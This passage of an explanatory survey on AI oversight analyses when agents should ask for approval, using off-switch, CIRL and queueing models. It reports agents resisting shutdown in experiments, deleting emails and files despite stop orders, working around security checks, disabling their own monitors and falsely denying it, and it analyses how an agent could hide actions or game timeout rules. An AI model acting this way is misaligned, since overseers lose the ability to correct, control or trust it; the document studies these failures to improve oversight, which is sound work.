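| Ask and oversee at every step | −18 |
| Ask and oversee only at the two risky steps | about 10 |

The paper gives 21 for the last strategy, but that figure appears to leave out the costs of asking and overseeing. With those costs included, that strategy is still the best of the three.

On 30 tasks that the models hadn't trained on, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. At risky steps, the agent asked and the human oversaw more than 99% of the time. At safe steps, the agent asked 3.9% of the time and the human oversaw 2.7% of the time. In the simulation, a step was always safe if the agent asked and the human oversaw, so these rates imply almost no violations.

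These experiments don't show that two players who start out never asking and never overseeing can learn to do either. In the grid, both players started by intervening about half the time, and the language models started at about 85% at risky steps because their instructions told them to look out for risks. The stakes were also high compared with the burden of asking and overseeing. Just before a step into lava, asking was worthwhile if the chance of oversight was above 0.2%, compared with 20% in the deletion example. In the second experiment, the "human" was the same kind of model as the agent and read the same description of each step, whereas a real person might judge the risks differently.

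### A question as a warning

In the Oversight Game, both players know the situation equally well, so a question only gives the human a chance to intervene. But an agent has often seen something the human hasn't, and then its decision to ask also gives the human evidence about the situation, as in the operating-system example.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also considers a user who ignores this evidence and decides as if the AI hadn't asked. It calls this realistic because experiments suggest that people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead. Giving such a user more information can make the result worse.

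Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, calculates what this kind of user can lose. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors can tell whether a shelf bracket is broken. The operator can't see the bracket, but she knows how much she values each outcome:

| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if the bracket is broken |
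|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | −1,000 | 0 | 70% |
| The item falls | −700 | 0 | 20% |
| Normal retrieval | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | 200 | 15% | 0 |
| 30% faster | 500 | 80% | 0 |
| Average value | | 430 | −840 |

The operator thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the bracket is broken. The robot doesn't know her values. It thinks she is equally likely to have the values in the table or to accept the retrieval even with a broken bracket. A question costs 100, and checking is free. She can only approve the retrieval or stop it.

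An operator with the values in the table and no other information expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it. She would stop it only if she put the chance of a broken bracket above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. If she draws no conclusion from being asked, her estimate stays at 0.30 and she approves. Asking would then reduce the total value by 100 without changing the decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the retrieval goes ahead even when the robot has information showing that the bracket is broken.

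Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. When it asks, the operator knows the bracket is broken and stops the retrieval. This saves an average of 0.5 × 840 = 420, minus 100 for asking, for a net gain of 320. The bracket is broken 30% of the time, so the arrangement gains an average of 96 compared with never asking.

Tong proves that the robot should then ask about a broken bracket if it thinks there is more than a 100/840 chance, or about 12%, that the operator would want to stop the retrieval. The 0.30 has no effect on this threshold, because the question removes her doubt about the bracket. It matters only to an operator who ignores what the question implies. For her, a safer warehouse can lead to worse results, as these averages for an operator with the values in the table show:

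| Chance of a broken bracket | She ignores what the question implies | She treats the question as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 218 | 218 |
| 0.30 | 49 | 271 |
| 0.10 | 303 | 377 |

At 0.40, the operator is worried enough to stop any retrieval the robot asks her about, so it asks whenever the bracket is broken. At 0.30, she would approve the retrieval, so the robot no longer asks. The loss from the extra accidents outweighs the benefit of fewer broken brackets.

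Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, Tong's robot can't cancel the retrieval on its own. If it could cancel whenever the bracket was broken, it would save an average of 420 without asking, minus whatever the retrieval was worth to the other type of operator. Cancelling would be better than asking unless that operator valued the risky retrieval at more than 200. A warning is therefore most useful when the agent knows about a danger but can't tell whether the person would accept it.

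### Keeping questions rare

A question works as a warning only if the robot usually doesn't ask. Suppose it also asks about some safe retrievals, those from sound shelves, and the operator knows how often. The average gain starts at 96 and falls by about 22 for each additional 10% of safe retrievals it asks about, because she stops good retrievals and the robot spends more on questions. The gain reaches zero at about 44%. Above 84%, a question is such weak evidence that she approves every time, and if the robot asks about everything, it loses 100 per retrieval.

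The same problem arises in banking. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models banks that must report suspicious transactions to the government. In the model, the government fines a bank for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting an innocent customer. If the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by also reporting transactions that are less suspicious. In the extreme case they report everything, and the government learns nothing from a report. This fits what happened in the United States, where fines and reports increased while prosecutions fell, although estimates of money laundering stayed stable.

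Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less informative. A developer who penalizes an agent for each harmful action it didn't ask about, but never for an unnecessary question, gives it the same incentive the banks have. The asking cost, c, can therefore help the person as well as the agent, because she learns more from the agent's questions if it has to take that cost into account.

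Asking less often can also restore a busy overseer's attention. Suppose half of the deletions are 97% likely to be good and the other half 83%, for an average of 90%, and the agent can tell the two groups apart. With an attention price of 6, a rationally inattentive overseer who receives every request approves them all without looking. If the agent asks only about the 83% group and she knows this, she rejects about two thirds of the bad deletions in that group, but also about 43% of the good ones.

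An agent can't achieve the same effect by writing that a request is important. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI output can seem competent without being accurate, so the person has to check it. If adding a warning label has no downside for the agent, it can put one on every request. How often an agent asks is harder to fake, if the person can see the actions it took without asking.

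### How questions gain credibility

The operator also has to learn whether the robot's questions signal a hazard. Suppose each retrieval has a separate 30% chance of being hazardous. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the robot asks only about hazards and a 95% chance that it asks about 90% of retrievals at random. If it asks about the first retrieval, she puts the chance of a hazard at 31% and approves. If it completes the first retrieval without asking, its next question is more credible, because she now thinks the robot is more likely to be selective. That question raises her estimate to 38%, which is enough for her to stop the retrieval.

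Two sides can even develop a shared meaning without reasoning about each other. In a game the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both win if the act suits the state. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) studies players who learn only from what has worked. All choices start with equal weight, each success adds weight to the choices that led to it, and players make each choice with probability proportional to its weight.

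With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, earlier researchers had proved that this process eventually produces a perfect code. Hu and colleagues show that, in larger games, the players' success rate rises on average and levels off, but the code may be imperfect because the players use one signal for several states or several signals for one state. In one of their examples, the code is 80% as effective as a perfect one. When one state is much more likely than the other, even the simplest game can end with no communication. This is a concern for oversight, because hazards are usually rare.

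An adversary may also try to damage the credibility of warnings. Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, model an expert who warns about an attack that an adversary can delay. The delay makes earlier warnings look like false alarms and increases "warning fatigue". The delay also gives the expert a reason not to exaggerate, since too many false alarms would make later warnings useless.

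Tong's repeated game concerns a hazard that persists, such as a bracket that stays broken. Even an operator who ignores questions can learn about it from the results of earlier retrievals. Tong proves that if the robot keeps acting and the results contain any evidence of the hazard, the operator's estimate of the hazard's probability eventually approaches certainty. The average number of retrievals before she would step in depends on how much she learns from each result. Suppose a costly jam occurs in 30% of retrievals with a broken bracket and in 20% of those without one. Tong's formula then gives an average of between 6 and 21 retrievals before her estimate rises from 0.30 to above 0.34.

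The robot can speed this up by asking. In this part of the model, the operator decides whether to intervene before she takes the current question into account, so she lets the first hazardous retrieval go ahead. From the next round on, she knows the bracket is broken and stops each retrieval the robot asks about. The robot spends 100 on a question every round but saves 840 a round only from the second round on. Asking is therefore better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop the retrieval is above 100/(840γ), where γ is the discount factor per round. If γ is 0.9, the delay raises the threshold from about 12% to 13%.

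That comparison is with a team that never intervenes, however many stacks topple. In the warehouse example, the first hazardous retrieval always gives the operator enough evidence to step in next time. Even a normal retrieval raises her estimate that the bracket is broken to 46%, because it is twice as likely with a broken bracket as with a sound one. Asking early therefore costs 100 and saves nothing. It would help only if the results were less revealing, as they are with the jams.

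The one-round lag is tolerable here only because the hazard persists. If each question concerned a different folder, a response one round later would be too late for the folder that prompted it. Tong's operator also knows from the start that the robot asks only about hazards, so the model shows how she learns about the bracket but not how she comes to believe the robot's warnings.

Tong's exact thresholds apply to two types of robot, two types of operator and a person who can only approve or stop. They also assume that what the robot knows is unrelated to what the operator wants. Tong doesn't work out the best plan over many rounds or compare early questions with learning from results. Another open problem is what happens when one action changes the situation for the next, as when a toppled stack blocks the aisle.

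## Agents that are overconfident or want something else

In most of the cases so far, an agent that skipped a question was right to do so, because its beliefs were accurate and it wanted what the person wanted. But an agent can misjudge how often it is right, or have a goal the person doesn't share.

### Overconfidence

Suppose the deletion agent estimates that 98% of its deletions are good, when only 90% are. It values an immediate deletion at 0.98 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.88, so it will wait at most 20 × ln(0.98/0.88), or about 2.2 hours, for a free and perfect answer. With an accurate estimate, it would wait up to 16.2 hours.

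If the overseer takes eight hours to reply, the agent deletes the folder without asking, because it estimates that acting is worth 0.88 and asking 0.66. The true values are 0.40 and 0.60, so the agent loses about 0.20 per folder compared with asking, when it expected to gain 0.22.

The loss depends on how fast the overseer is:

| Time to reply | Overconfident agent | Accurate agent | Expected loss from overconfidence |
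|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | asks | asks | 0 |
| 3 hours | acts | asks | 0.37 |
| 8 hours | acts | asks | 0.20 |
| 14 hours | acts | asks | 0.05 |
| 24 hours | acts | acts | 0 |

An overseer who always replies within two hours prevents the whole loss, even if nobody knows that the agent is overconfident.

Agents can also be too cautious. If the agent thought only 85% of its deletions were good, it would wait up to 42.8 hours, and a reply that took 24 hours would reduce the value of each deletion by 0.13. When questions are free, though, an overly cautious agent can lose at most the 0.4 it would have gained by acting. The loss from being too bold has no such limit if the agent also underestimates the harm it can do. If a bad deletion loses 50 and the agent thinks it loses 5, acting is worth −4.1.

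Overconfidence can also make an agent disobey. Suppose a reviewer who is right 80% of the time tells the agent not to delete the folder. The agent's belief falls from 0.98 to 0.92, which is still above 5/6, so it would go ahead unless her refusal was binding. But the true chance that the deletion is good is now 0.69, so deleting it loses 0.85 on average.

### A mistake in the goal

An agent may also be wrong about what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies this in a series of small games, designed in response to the off-switch game. The human knows a number, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent has to infer it from her orders. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

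In 90% of cases, the agent has the correct reward function, the formula it uses to value outcomes. In the other 10%, the formula contains a sign error, so the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 whatever θ is, so the faulty agent takes the risky action even if the human orders the safe one. There is a 5% chance that the agent is faulty and θ is 1, which subtracts 2.5 from the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative and the human would do better without the agent.

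Carey then adds a shutdown order, which the human can give after the agent has chosen the risky action but before it does any harm. The faulty agent ignores the order because it values continuing at 2 or more and shutting down at 0. Learning more about θ wouldn't change its decision, because the mistake is in the formula, not in its estimate of θ.

The programmers could instead hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders. The human then orders the safe action first and a shutdown second. A correct agent takes the safe action and gets 1, while a faulty one takes the risky action, then shuts down and gets 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the situation in which the shutdown order works, a faulty agent will avoid it, and the average is negative again.

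The off-switch theorems assume that the agent's reward function and starting beliefs are correct, so they don't apply to these games. Carey also shows that the "Should Robots be Obedient?" test for missing features can fail. Suppose an agent can't tell a good action from a bad one and treats them as a single action. The human always chooses the good one, so the agent seems to predict her perfectly and passes the test. When the agent then chooses for itself, it takes the bad one every time.

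One reply is that the agent should be uncertain about more things, including its own reward function. A shutdown order would then be evidence of a mistake. Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a person's request to shut down is a credible signal that continuing could end very badly, and that many agents that take this into account will prefer to shut down.

In Carey's game, even a small doubt would be enough reason for the faulty agent to obey a shutdown order. Suppose the agent thinks its formula might have the wrong sign, and knows that the human gives the wrong order 1% of the time. If the formula were right, she would order a shutdown only by mistake. Based on that order alone, the agent should obey if it initially put the chance of a sign error above about 1.1%.

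This works only because the agent considers the particular mistake the programmers made. Doubt about the sign wouldn't help an agent that confuses two actions. Carey argues that a reliably corrigible agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Russell and Yudkowsky's disagreement over fully updated deference was about much the same problem. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The agent must also have no incentive to remove it.

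### An agent that wants to act anyway

An agent might value the deletion at V whatever the person thinks of it, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for every task it finished. Cooperative games such as CIRL exclude this case by giving the agent and the person the same payoffs.

Let a be the chance that she approves. A refusal is worth nothing to the agent, and an approval is worth V after the delay. Acting at once is worth V, and asking is worth δaV. Acting at once is better if there is any delay or any chance of refusal, even if asking has no other drawback. Her answer has no value to this agent because it can only stop the agent from getting what it wants.

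The designers could penalize it for acting without approval. If they apply a penalty F with probability d, acting is worth V − dF, and the agent does at least as well by asking when

dF ≥ V(1 − δa)

If V is 1, a is 0.9 and δ is 0.8, the expected penalty has to be at least 0.28. The chance of refusal accounts for 0.10 of this and the delay for the other 0.18. If the designers don't always catch the agent, the penalty itself has to be larger:

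| Time to reply | Penalty needed if always applied | If applied one time in ten | If applied one time in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 0.14 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 4.5 hours | 0.28 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 8 hours | 0.40 | 4.0 | 40 |

If the agent can predict which deletions the person will refuse, a penalty based on the average chance of approval leads it to ask about the safest deletions and carry out the riskiest without asking. With an expected penalty of 0.28, it asks only when it thinks the chance of approval is at least 90%. It would ask about a deletion she is 97% likely to approve, but it would go ahead without asking if the chance were 83%, because an expected penalty of 0.34 would be needed to make it ask.

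An expected penalty of V would solve this, because it is large enough even when the agent is sure the overseer will refuse. Another solution is to penalize only unapproved deletions that turn out to be bad. If the overseer is always right, the agent then expects to lose (1 − a)dF by acting without approval, and this loss is largest when she is most likely to refuse. With dF at 2.8, the agent asks whenever the chance of approval is 90% or less.

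Either kind of penalty works only if the agent believes that the designers will apply it. Suppose they catch half of all unapproved deletions and set F at 0.56, so the expected penalty is 0.28. If the agent thinks they catch only 40%, it expects to lose 0.22 and acts without asking. Even if its estimate is wrong, the penalty comes too late to save the folder. If the agent thinks it will never be caught, no penalty is large enough to deter it. The same could happen if the penalty is a lower score in training and the agent believes that its training is over.

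Penalties also give the agent a reason to hide what it has done. In the example, it would gain 0.28 by avoiding detection completely, as much as the benefit of not asking.

### Making the agent indifferent

Designers can also remove the agent's reason to avoid a refusal. The oldest version of this approach, utility indifference, compensates the agent so that it expects as much utility after a shutdown order as it would have without one. In the deletion example, the agent would receive V whether the person approved or refused. Asking would then be worth δV, and only the delay would still favour acting first. With δ at 0.8, the expected penalty needed to make the agent ask falls from 0.28 to 0.20. Designers could also compensate the agent for the delay, but it would then have no preference between asking and acting, and any small advantage of acting would lead it to act without asking.

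Carey found the same weakness in a version of the shutdown game. If avoiding the shutdown order would leave the compensated agent slightly worse off, it lets the human stop it. If avoiding the order would leave it slightly better off, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the order. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because then even a correct agent shuts down and does nothing useful. Designers could tell the agent to defer to the human whenever it is indifferent, but a fully compensated agent would be indifferent wherever it could shut down, so it would defer about everything.

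*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews further objections to this kind of compensation. The agent has no reason to maintain equipment that it needs only for shutting down, or to avoid creating other programs that ignore shutdown orders. A later method, causal indifference, deals with both problems by having the agent plan as if something outside its control determined the human's instruction, so that it prepares for every instruction. The agent still has no reason to make sure that the human is well informed. It would wait for Alice's answer, but might not check that she knew the folder contained her only copy of a contract.

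### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt propose a standard for the agent's behaviour, whatever its motives. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets these conditions:

- It is obedient. If the human asks it to shut down, it does, along with any other agents it has created.
- It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that she asks it to shut down whenever she has reason to expect that continuing would be worse.
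- It is cautious, so that shutting it down does no net harm on average. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

They prove that such an agent does no net harm on average:

1. When the human's information suggests that continuing would be worse than shutting down, she asks for a shutdown because she is vigilant, and the agent complies because it is obedient.
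2. In every other case, continuing is expected to be at least as good as shutting down.
3. The agent therefore does at least as well on average as one that always shuts down, and caution ensures that this is worth at least 0.

Unlike the off-switch theorems, this result doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty or on whether it maximizes anything. The standard is therefore easier to test, because nobody has to look inside the agent. But the guarantee is weak, since it rules out a loss on average without protecting any particular folder. An overseer who knows only that the average deletion is worth 0.4 counts as vigilant even if she approves every deletion without looking, because the definition doesn't require her to find out more.

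Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the standard requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. It also permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer and manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good. They also consider agents that shut down when they should without waiting for an order. These need less supervision, but they could still meet this second standard while manipulating the human if they worked out when to stop. Designers also need a way to build such an agent, and Carey and Everitt found no existing method that gave systems a reason to accept correction in every plausible toy example.

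### How hard is the problem?

Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance to shutdown is weaker than it looks. Thorstad's targets include a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under the theorem's six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Such an agent resembles the one that values its action at V and so acts before anyone can refuse.

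In reply, Thorstad separates what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has made a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could likewise prefer to continue, but prefer to stop once asked. Someone who expects an agent to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning has to explain why it would care so little about those wishes. By this reasoning, designers shouldn't assume that every agent is like the one that wants V regardless, or that theirs isn't.

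Thorstad also examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. With instructions to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

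Three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when researchers at Google DeepMind told them how to shut down. They also stopped when told that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to explain if they were trying to preserve themselves. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the original result. Thorstad also notes that the task involved no serious harm, so it is weak evidence of what a model would do if the stakes were high.

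Some remedies also make agents less useful. Thornley and others have trained agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or extend the game and collect two. An ordinary agent extends the game, but an agent trained to be neutral does so only half the time, however many coins it could gain. Thorstad argues that developers should find out why agents resist shutdown before accepting this kind of loss.

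### Agents that acted without permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails she should archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. She told it three times from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and shut it down.

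Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), says the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long session to save space. Her instruction was lost in the process. If she is right, there is no sign that the agent had an incentive to disobey her, and a penalty wouldn't have helped, because the agent no longer had the instruction. A confirmation step built into the email program would still have worked, much like Carey's separate shutdown module.

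The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new orders to stop. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later told Yue that it had violated her instruction and promised not to do so again, but an apology written afterwards is poor evidence of what caused the behaviour.

OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a similar problem that several developers reported that summer. Such reports can establish that nobody authorized the deletions, but they rarely show whether the agent lost, misread or ignored an instruction.

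A model's developer has better evidence because it can examine the agent's full record of its work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that researchers asked to improve a public benchmark and told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The benchmark's own instructions were to post results publicly on the website GitHub, and the model did so despite restrictions meant to prevent it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it and used the method, so the reversal loss, K, was high.

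This case involves both a misreading and something closer to an incentive. The model gave the benchmark's instructions priority over those of the people it worked for, and it persisted where earlier models had given up. In a second, clearer case from the report, a security check blocked the model while it was trying to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model continued and wrote openly that it was working around the check, so pursuit of its task explains its behavior better than a misunderstanding does. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better.

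Foretellix's *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026) points out that OpenAI's published rules already covered the GitHub case. Under those rules, a model should ask the user before a costly or irreversible action if its instructions are unclear. OpenAI's public test suite has 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions come first, but none for the clauses about confirming an irreversible action. OpenAI says it tests agents internally, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

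In October 2026, OpenAI reported two more cases, in which agents weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. One agent treated an instruction not to send messages as a reason to turn off security alerts. The other removed a monitor while making one program match another, then told the user it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

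On this evidence, both cases began with a misreading, but the false denial is harder to explain that way. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Both possibilities matter for penalties, because an agent that turns off a monitor reduces d whatever its reason.

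*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. Of these, 25 involved some deception as well as overreach, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR includes only deliberate violations, so the catalogue shows that incentives can cause overreach but not how often they do. It also leaves out many of the cheating attempts METR found in its own tests, and most of the other cases come from what companies chose to publish. OpenAI began reporting incidents under a new disclosure framework only in September 2026, with the six cases described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

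None of the agents in METR's catalogue took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. For agents like these, designers can raise d by checking the logs, although the agent will have acted by then.

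## Timeouts, review queues and other approval rules

A designer can't guarantee that an agent's beliefs are accurate, but can choose when it has to ask, who answers and what happens if nobody does. These rules work by changing the quantities in the earlier calculations, and each has a price:

| Rule | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Group several actions into one request | Lowers c for each action | The first action waits for the last |
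| Keep a reviewer on call | Lowers τ | The reviewer is sometimes idle |
| Require two approvals | Catches more bad actions, so q rises for those | More good actions blocked, higher c, often higher τ |
| Put the decisive evidence first in the request | Lowers λ | The reviewer depends on what the agent chose to show |
| Keep deleted files for a month | Lowers K | Storage, and no help with actions like sending an email |
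| Set a time limit for the answer | Caps τ | Good actions cancelled or bad ones let through |
| Block the action in software until someone approves | None of these, but the agent can't skip the question | Delay even when acting at once would be better |

Grouping requests can help with the 100 deletions from earlier, each 99% likely to be good. If the agent asks about each one separately, the fees total 10, but the expected loss prevented is only 5. If the fee is mainly for the interruption, ten requests covering ten folders each bring the total down to 1. But the first folder in each group has to wait for the other nine. If a new deletion comes up every six minutes, a grouped request to a perfect and instant reviewer is worth about 0.96 per folder, slightly more than the 0.94 from acting without asking. If one comes up every hour, it is worth only about 0.79.

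### When nobody answers

Suppose the deletion agent, with its usual belief of 0.9, asks a perfect reviewer a free question. Her reply time is exponentially distributed with a mean of eight hours. The timeout rule determines what happens if she hasn't answered within a set limit. The agent can cancel the deletion, hold it and leave the request open, or treat her silence as permission. Holding is worth 0.64 whatever the limit is. The other two rules give these results:

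| Time limit | Value if silence cancels | Value if silence permits | Bad deletions that go ahead if silence permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.10 | 0.44 | 88% |
| 4 hours | 0.32 | 0.52 | 61% |
| 8 hours | 0.48 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 24 hours | 0.63 | 0.64 | 5% |

Holding does best because this reviewer always answers eventually, so her answer is worth waiting for however long she has been silent. If 30% of requests never reach her, holding is worth only 0.45, while treating silence as permission after 24 hours is worth 0.48, because an unreviewed deletion is still worth 0.4 on average. At a belief of 0.8, an unreviewed deletion loses 0.2 on average, so permission would be the wrong default.

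An agent that waits for an answer also needs some check that its question reached the right person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A limit on waiting, after which the agent had to confirm the recipient or report that it was stuck, would have ended the wait.

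Cancelling a deletion when nobody answers within the time limit gives the agent a reason not to ask. If the limit is shorter than about 5.6 hours, asking has a lower expected value than the 0.40 from deleting the folder at once, so an agent that is free to skip the question will skip it. With a fee of 0.1, the limit has to be at least 8.6 hours for asking to be worthwhile. The rule protects the folder only if the deletion tool cannot run without approval. With a four-hour limit, enforcing approval this way lowers the expected value of each deletion from 0.40 to 0.32 if the agent's belief is accurate, but raises it from -0.20 to 0.29 if only 80% of the deletions are really good.

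Treating silence as permission has the opposite effect on incentives. An agent that shares the reviewer's aims will always ask if asking itself carries no penalty, since the worst that can happen is a delay. But the reviewer has to catch each bad action before the time limit, and an agent pursuing an action she would reject benefits from any delay in her reply. Suppose she takes two hours on average to reply during the day, doesn't look at requests overnight, and has a limit of four hours. A bad deletion proposed in the morning goes ahead 14% of the time, while one proposed at ten in the evening always goes ahead. Counting only working hours towards the limit would prevent default approvals overnight, but the agent could still send its request when she was busiest.

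Silence can also be evidence against a request, because a reviewer may approve routine requests quickly and set aside the ones that worry her. If she answers 60% of good requests within the time limit but only 20% of bad ones, the chance that an unanswered deletion is good falls from 90% to 82%. Deleting the folder is justified only at 83% or above, so an agent that treated her silence as permission would lose value on average. Treating silence as permission therefore suits actions with a small K, which the agent could reasonably have taken first and had corrected later.

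### When agents share a reviewer

So far, the latency has been a fact about the reviewer. When many agents send her requests, it also depends on how often they ask. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per hour, and the reviewer handles them one at a time, in order, at an average rate of *s* per hour. If the time each review takes is exponentially distributed, the average time from question to answer is

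1/(s − a)

This is the standard single-server queue. With a reviewer who can handle ten requests an hour, the results for free questions and perfect answers are:

| Requests per hour | Average latency | Value of asking | Loss to other requests from one more question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 0.82 | 1.41 |
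| 9.9 | 10 hours | 0.60 | 19.8 |

The wait doubles between 9 and 9.5 requests an hour, then increases fivefold by 9.9. The last column gives the total value other requests lose by waiting longer. An agent that considers only its own deletion ignores this loss.

Suppose the agents together have 12 deletions an hour to consider. Answer times in this queue are exponentially distributed, so each agent will tolerate an average wait of up to 25 hours for a free answer, as calculated earlier. If every agent asks whenever that is better for its own deletion, requests rise to about 9.96 an hour and the average wait reaches 25 hours. Asking is then worth 0.4, the same as acting, so the reviewer adds nothing even though she works almost without a break. The best rate is about 9.1 requests an hour, with an average wait of just over an hour. At that rate, her answers add about 4.1 an hour compared with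 never asking.

A designer could reach the best rate by adding a penalty per question to c in each agent's calculation. The penalty would be about 0.45, roughly the loss each question imposes on the other agents. Agents with the least to gain from an answer would stop asking first, such as one that is 99% sure of a deletion and gains at most 0.05. A fixed quota is simpler, but it may turn away the requests that most need review.

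Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average latency at 9.5 requests an hour from two hours to about eight minutes, but each reviewer would be idle a little more than half the time. An organization that keeps its reviewers fully occupied should therefore expect long waits. Congestion is especially dangerous if an action goes ahead when nobody answers in time, because an agent could get a bad action through just by filling the queue. With a four-hour limit, 2% of answers come too late at 9 requests an hour and 67% at 9.9, if the reviewer still works through the expired requests.

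### Choosing what to review

If a reviewer can't look at everything, the designer has to decide how much she must see and which cases to send her. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models an AI whose work is correct with some known probability and a reviewer who checks a share of it and corrects some of the mistakes she sees. To reach a target for overall quality, the share reviewed must be at least

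(target − AI's success rate) / (AI's error rate × share of mistakes the reviewer catches)

Suppose the AI is right 55% of the time and the reviewer catches 65% of the mistakes she sees. To reach a target of 80% accuracy, she must review about 85% of the work. If the required share is above 100%, even reviewing everything would miss the target, and the designer needs a better agent or a better reviewer.

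Azevedo also derives a rule for dividing work among types of task, assuming that the burden of oversight grows with the square of the amount of supervised work given to the AI and that a minimum amount of correct output is required. If the AI's success rate on a type of task is x, the amount of that work to give it under supervision is proportional to x√(x(1 − x)), up to a cap based on its record. This amount peaks when x is 75%, because at lower success rates too much of the work needs correcting, and at higher ones the reviewer rarely finds a mistake. The formula leaves out how much harm a mistake does, so it would give the same result for deleting files as for correcting spelling if the AI were equally good at both.

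A third formula estimates how long a system can run before people need to step in. It divides the system's margin above its quality target by the rate at which quality declines. In a partly reconstructed software project with 2,400 items, the best achievable quality was about 0.86 and the target was 0.75. After a deduction for the complexity of the workflow, the margin was 0.064. With quality falling by 0.012 per period, the project could run for about 5.3 periods. In Azevedo's simulations, systems ran for less time when quality declined faster, as the formula predicts, but it overestimated the times by about 20%. The simulator used the same assumptions as the formulas, so we can't tell from these tests how well the rules would work with real reviewers.

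A designer needs a record of what the agent proposed as well as what finally happened. At the same project's code-review stage, 62% of the work was right before correction and 90% afterwards. A designer who looked only at the corrected results would think the AI deserved far more independence than it did. In a simulation, policies based on corrected results gave an AI 36% too much authority.

Azevedo's minimum share assumes that the reviewer sees a representative sample of the work. If the agent can identify its doubtful actions, she can review a smaller share. In the earlier example, half of the deletions are 97% likely to be good and the other half 83%. If a perfect reviewer sees only the doubtful half, 98.5% of cases end correctly. With a random sample, she would have to review 85% of the deletions to get the same result.

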